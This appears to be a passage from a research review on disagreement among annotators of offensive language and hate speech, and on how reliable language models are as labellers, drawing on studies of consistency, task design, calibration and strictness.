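| Photographs of outdoor scenes | Overlapping labels | 84.97% | 86.29% |
| Word classes in tweets | Ambiguous language | 79.96% | 80.01% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something already mentioned | Ambiguity and carelessness | 92.95% | 93.00% |
| Tiny pictures of animals and vehicles | Blurred images | 66.58% | 63.89% |
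| Arabic tweets, misogynistic or not | Annotators' own views | 77.79% | 76.83% |

The adjustment helped with the outdoor scenes, where a photograph of a skyscraper can be both "tall building" and "inside city". Annotators had to choose between the two labels more or less at random, and the image shows that both fit, so the model can learn to be less certain in such cases. The Arabic tweets had three annotators, chosen for their conservative, moderate and liberal views. Their disagreement came from their beliefs, which the text of a tweet does not contain. On these tweets, the adjustment made the model slightly less accurate and moved its probabilities further from the annotators' actual split.

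Uma and colleagues conclude that the method copes with overlapping labels but not with personal bias. The evidence is thin, because each kind of disagreement appears in only one or two datasets, which also differ in many other ways. The Arabic test set had 145 tweets, so the drop in accuracy amounts to one or two tweets. If the explanation is right, it matters for offensive language, where both kinds of disagreement occur. A scheme that lists "offensive" beside "insulting" creates overlap that a model could learn to recognise and a better scheme would remove. A better scheme would not remove disagreement between annotators who have different thresholds for what counts as offensive.

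### One label or many?

One argument for a single label is that a platform should treat two users who post the same insult alike, and users should be able to find out beforehand what it forbids. Under prescriptive guidelines, an outvoted annotator has usually misapplied a rule, and there is little reason to preserve the mistake. Annotators also change about a quarter of their own answers when they see a text again, so a lone dissenting vote is often not a settled opinion. A single label is easy to check, and a user who appeals can ask which rule it follows.

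The case against treating higher agreement as a better gold standard is strongest when the outvoted people are the ones under attack. In the 2023 competition, three Muslim immigrants in Britain and three people in a control group labelled the Brexit tweets. Whenever the two groups completely disagreed about a tweet, the immigrants saw hate and the control group did not. Careless mistakes would not produce such a one-sided pattern. Each of these disagreements was a three-to-three tie, so the competition's rule for ties made the official hard label random. A larger control group would have outvoted the immigrants every time.

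The Social Bias Inference Corpus has a weaker version of the same problem. White annotators supplied 80% of its labels and Black annotators 4%. Arhin and colleagues report that White annotators' labels differed from the final label 12.2% of the time, compared with 17.4% for Black annotators' labels. Recruiting more people from the groups under attack would give those groups more weight, but it would also expose the recruits to more abuse aimed at them, a concern that the 2026 HateXplain study raises.

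The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a platform can enforce one decision per post and still keep every annotator's answer. It can publish the rule that turns the answers into a decision, for example that it removes a post if half of the annotators from the targeted group find it hateful.

The harder dispute is over whose objections should count in that rule. Pedersen mentions people who are sincerely offended by any profanity, for religious or cultural reasons. They are also a minority, and if their judgement decided what was offensive, the platform would have to remove every friendly use of a swear word.

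## Can a language model's labels and confidence scores replace an annotator's?

The main reason to use a language model as an annotator is cost. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, a September 2026 study by Thomas Reiter and colleagues, estimates that GPT-5.4 could label 3,000 tweets three times each for about $12, and that the smaller GPT-4o-mini could do the same for 73 cents.

A project instructs a language model much as it would a human annotator, by sending its definitions, usually an example or two, the text and the required answer format. The model replies with a short code, such as "OL, NH" for a tweet that is offensive language but not hate speech. The project can also ask for a confidence percentage after each label. The labels look like a person's, but the usual checks on human labels can mislead when the annotator is a model.

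### Three answers from one model are not three annotators

Suppose a prescriptive project has three annotators who each label 80% of posts correctly and make mistakes independently. Their majority vote will be right 89.6% of the time. If the project instead runs a model with 80% accuracy three times and gets the same labels each time, the majority vote will still be right 80% of the time. Perfect agreement between the runs shows only that the model's labels are consistent.

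Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, give a formula for the error of an average of *k* estimates:

expected squared error = bias² + *rV* + (1 − *r*)*V* / *k*

Here *V* is how much single estimates vary, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. Collecting more estimates shrinks only the last term. The first few extra annotators help considerably because people vary a lot. Answers from one model vary little, so extra runs reduce the error only slightly and leave the model's bias unchanged.

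Using several models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) notes that models from different companies can make correlated errors. The Dawid-Skene method assumes that annotators err independently. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a study of accounting texts, points out that models with shared training data violate this assumption, and that correlated errors can change which label the votes best support.

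Models also label texts consistently when people disagree about them. In *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran models from 2023 and 2024 on Leonardelli and colleagues' tweets, varying the randomness of the answers. Even where the five human annotators had split three to two, the models' agreement with themselves stayed above a kappa of 0.75. If the two labels were equally common, a kappa of 0.75 would mean that a model repeated about 88% of its labels. Abercrombie and colleagues found that people relabelling contested tweets from the same collection repeated only about three quarters of their labels.

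The models matched the human majority on only about 57% of the tweets that split the annotators. As with HateXplain's disputed posts, that may be close to the best possible score. But because the models' answers are so consistent, they are a poor guide to which tweets are contested.

### One model, twelve ways of asking

Reiter and colleagues tested seven models on the 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues had used to compare screen layouts for human annotators. They kept the definitions constant and varied three things:

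- whether the model labelled offensive language and hate speech in separate requests, or together with one or the other first
- whether each prompt contained one tweet or six
- whether the prompt asked for a confidence score

These choices make 12 task designs, and each model labelled every tweet three times with each design. The table gives average kappas for the two questions combined. The last column compares the model's labels with the human majority.

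| Model | Repeated runs | Different task designs | Human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Median of all comparisons | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

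A team that checked only repeated runs would choose Llama 4, although GPT-5.4 was more stable across designs and closer to the human labels.

The share of tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design. Much of that range came from the choice of model, as GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6% and GPT-4o-mini 39.8%. Putting six tweets in one prompt lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. It raised the share labelled hate speech by 11 points with Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it by 4 points with Llama 3.1 70B, so a correction for one model could make another's labels worse.

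A project that labelled 3,000 tweets would normally report a margin of error of about 1.7 points for the share of hate speech. When Reiter and colleagues added the variation between runs, designs and models, the margin grew to 17.7 points. For offensive language, it grew from 1.5 to 12.8 points. The variance grew by factors of 110.6 and 76.7, but these factors depend on the sample size. With 300 tweets, they would be only about 12 and 9, because sampling error would be larger. Llama 3.1 8B probably inflates all these increases, because its results were unstable even when nothing changed.

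People are sensitive to task design too. Across the five layouts in the experiment by Kern and colleagues, the standard deviation was 3.3 points for the share labelled offensive and 2.7 for hate speech. The models' standard deviations across all 12 designs were 5.6 and 5.7, but half of those designs asked for confidence, which none of the human versions did. Across the other six, they were 4.6 and 5.1, or 1.4 and 1.9 times the human figures. The remaining gap may be partly due to the six-tweet prompts, which had no counterpart in the human versions.

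Asking both questions together lowered the share of items that people labelled offensive by 6.0 points, but raised the share that models labelled offensive by 2.7 points. A pilot with human annotators therefore can't show how the same layout will affect a model's labels.

### What does 90% confidence refer to?

About 90% of the labels a model gives with 90% confidence should be right. Offensive language often has no agreed label to check against, so Reiter and colleagues compared each label with four others: the same model's label from another run, its label under another design, one human annotator's label and the human majority label.

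They measured the mismatch with expected calibration error. It sorts the labels into ten bands by stated confidence, finds the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of labels that matched, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bands more weight:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of labels in the band) × |average confidence − share that matched|

Suppose a model labels 100 posts. For 60 of them, its average confidence is 95% and 80% of its labels match the annotator's. For the other 40, its average confidence is 75% and 65% match. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. An error of zero would mean that average confidence equalled the match rate in each group.

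| Label compared with | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, another run | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| The same model, another design | 0.050 | 0.059 |
| The human majority | 0.160 | 0.111 |
| One human annotator | 0.218 | 0.163 |

Each model's confidence scores predicted its other answers much better than they predicted human answers. Calibration error was lower when the scores were compared with answers from another design than with answers from another run, even though the models agreed more with their own reruns. This is probably because the models repeated their answers across runs more often than their stated confidence implied, and calibration error counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

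Part of the error against a single annotator is unavoidable, since no label can match a randomly chosen annotator 90% of the time if annotators often disagree. The error against the human majority, a fairer comparison, is smaller but still substantial.

Some of Reiter and colleagues' results suggest that stated confidence measures the stability of labels across designs quite well for the best model, GPT-5.4, although they conclude that stated confidence does not measure it. GPT-5.4 changed its label for offensive language on 14.3% of tweets when the design changed. In a random pair of tweets, one whose label changed and one whose label didn't, the tweet whose label changed has the lower average confidence about 93% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure is 71%. Low confidence from a strong model can therefore show which of its labels are likely to change with the design, but not which ones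 people would reject.

Asking the model for its confidence also changed the labels, raising the share labelled offensive by 2.3 points and lowering the share labelled hate speech by 1.0. Putting six tweets in one prompt lowered average confidence in the offensive language labels by 6.6 points. A project that kept only labels above a fixed confidence would therefore discard more tweets if it grouped them to save money.

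A language model's high confidence in a label doesn't guarantee that even one person would agree with it. In *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, larger models had less uncertainty than smaller ones on labels that no human annotator had chosen.

### Do models and people disagree about the same texts?

The strongest evidence for treating models like human annotators comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published studies, such as whether a text is an example of negative campaigning. They labelled 100 texts per study themselves, without discussion, and gave 13 models the same instructions. On the seven questions where the three researchers agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64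 with them. On the other seven, the researchers' alpha was 0.28, and those models had alphas of 0.29 to 0.44 with them.

The models also disagreed with one another mostly on the texts that had divided the researchers, typically splitting about 11 to two on those texts. Rewriting one vague set of instructions raised the researchers' agreement from 0.27 to 0.64 and improved agreement with most of the recent models. Nakamura and colleagues therefore suggest using disagreement between models to find texts for human review. They acknowledge that their human benchmark is probably low, because the coders had no training or pilot. None of the questions was about offence, where personal thresholds may matter more.

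In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues compared the mistakes in more detail, again on a different task. Twenty-four linguistics students labelled sentences from 22 TED talks, two students to each talk. They decided whether each sentence was evaluative and, if so, whether it expressed Affect (a feeling), Judgement (of a person's behaviour or character) or Appreciation (of a thing or performance). A senior researcher labelled 440 of the sentences, and the study used those labels as the gold standard for three models. The table shows average Krippendorff's alpha.

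| Who is compared | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Qwen with the researcher | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama with the researcher | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral with the researcher | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Judgement was the hardest category for the students and for two of the three models, although the students' scores for the three categories hardly differed. It is the category closest to offensive language, because an insult such as "Our mayor is a clueless old fool" judges a person's character.

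Students and models made mistakes for different reasons. Students often disagreed about what a sentence was evaluating. For "I think it's been a weird 100 years", one student chose Appreciation, taking the years to be weird, and the other chose Judgement, taking the people to be weird. The models labelled too many sentences as Affect. They correctly labelled 84–90% of the Affect sentences but only 16–22% of the Judgement ones. Models and humans could label a sentence "Ambiguous", but the models and the researcher never chose this label for the same sentence.

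Imamovic and colleagues conclude that the models did better than the students. The evidence for this is limited because the gold standard is one person's judgements on a subjective task. The students were also not native speakers of English, and some may have been tired or uninterested.

The clearest comparison for hate speech is *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), in which nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, answered the ten questions of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The study used the Rasch model to place them on the human scale. All nine were stricter than the median human annotator, meaning they rated text as hateful more readily. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less strict (a correlation of 0.52). *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini also leaned towards strictness, labelling as hate 748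 texts that people had not and failing to label 270 that people had.

The Rasch model can correct for a language model that is equally strict about everything, but these language models weren't. They applied the overall "hate speech" label more readily than their other answers predicted, and were less ready to say that a comment involved dehumanisation, violence or genocide. All nine had lower thresholds for comments about Muslims than the human scale predicted, and most had higher thresholds for comments about gay people. Reversing the order of the questions made the four least capable models noticeably less strict.

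Agreement scores alone would not have revealed much of this. The models reached an alpha of 0.758 on the question about violence, far higher than the corpus's human annotators did. But the models' answers did not work as a scale, because moving from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" did not correspond to increasingly hateful comments.

A model's strictness can also vary between datasets. GPT-5.4 was stricter than the median person on this corpus, but on Reiter's tweets it found less hate speech than any of the five groups of human annotators.

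### Parts of the work that a model can take over

Models look most useful when a project wants to know how opinion is divided but can afford only a few annotators. Amin and colleagues asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 comments toxic, and compared the answers with ratings from at least 50 members of each group. A single model answer predicted women's ratings about as accurately as the average of three to five women's labels. So few labels give only a rough estimate of a group's opinion, but most projects have no more than three. Letting the models reason before answering could make their estimates worse, apparently because they began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of predicting opinion.

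Some projects let a model label everything after checking it against people. In *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026), Qwen3-14B labelled the whole corpus after reaching an average kappa of 0.588 against adjudicated human labels, close to the 0.643 between the human annotators before adjudication. The researchers had enriched the test set with hostile texts to get enough examples. Hostility is rare in the corpus itself, so a larger share of the posts the model marks as hostile will be false alarms there than in the test set.

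*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) describes a safer division of labour for labelling programmers' conversations. A model labels every conversation, a second program flags the labels most likely to be wrong, and people decide the flagged cases. Any mistakes the second program misses remain in the data, so the project would still need to check a random sample of unflagged conversations to estimate how many there are.

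Researchers can also use human labels on a random sample to correct the model's total. Suppose a model labels 40% of a large collection as hate speech. In a random sample, it labels 42% as hate speech and people label 33%. Subtracting the nine-point difference from 40% gives a corrected estimate of 31% for the collection. Wang and Li (2026, *Beyond Hard Labels*) tested a more elaborate version of this method with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked the models for a probability for each category instead of a single label.

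On comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, these probabilities were closer to the actual split among human annotators than single labels were, for all three models tested. Wang and Li then used 300 human-labelled comments to estimate how answers to the hate speech question differed between platforms. Adding Sonnet 5's single labels to the human labels reduced the typical error slightly, from 5.2 points to 4.8, and using its probabilities instead reduced it only to 4.7.

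The correction relies on the human labels, so it can't remove a mistake that the annotators share. It also applies only to totals and comparisons, such as an estimate of how much hate speech a platform contains, so it can't help a moderator decide about the post on the mayor.
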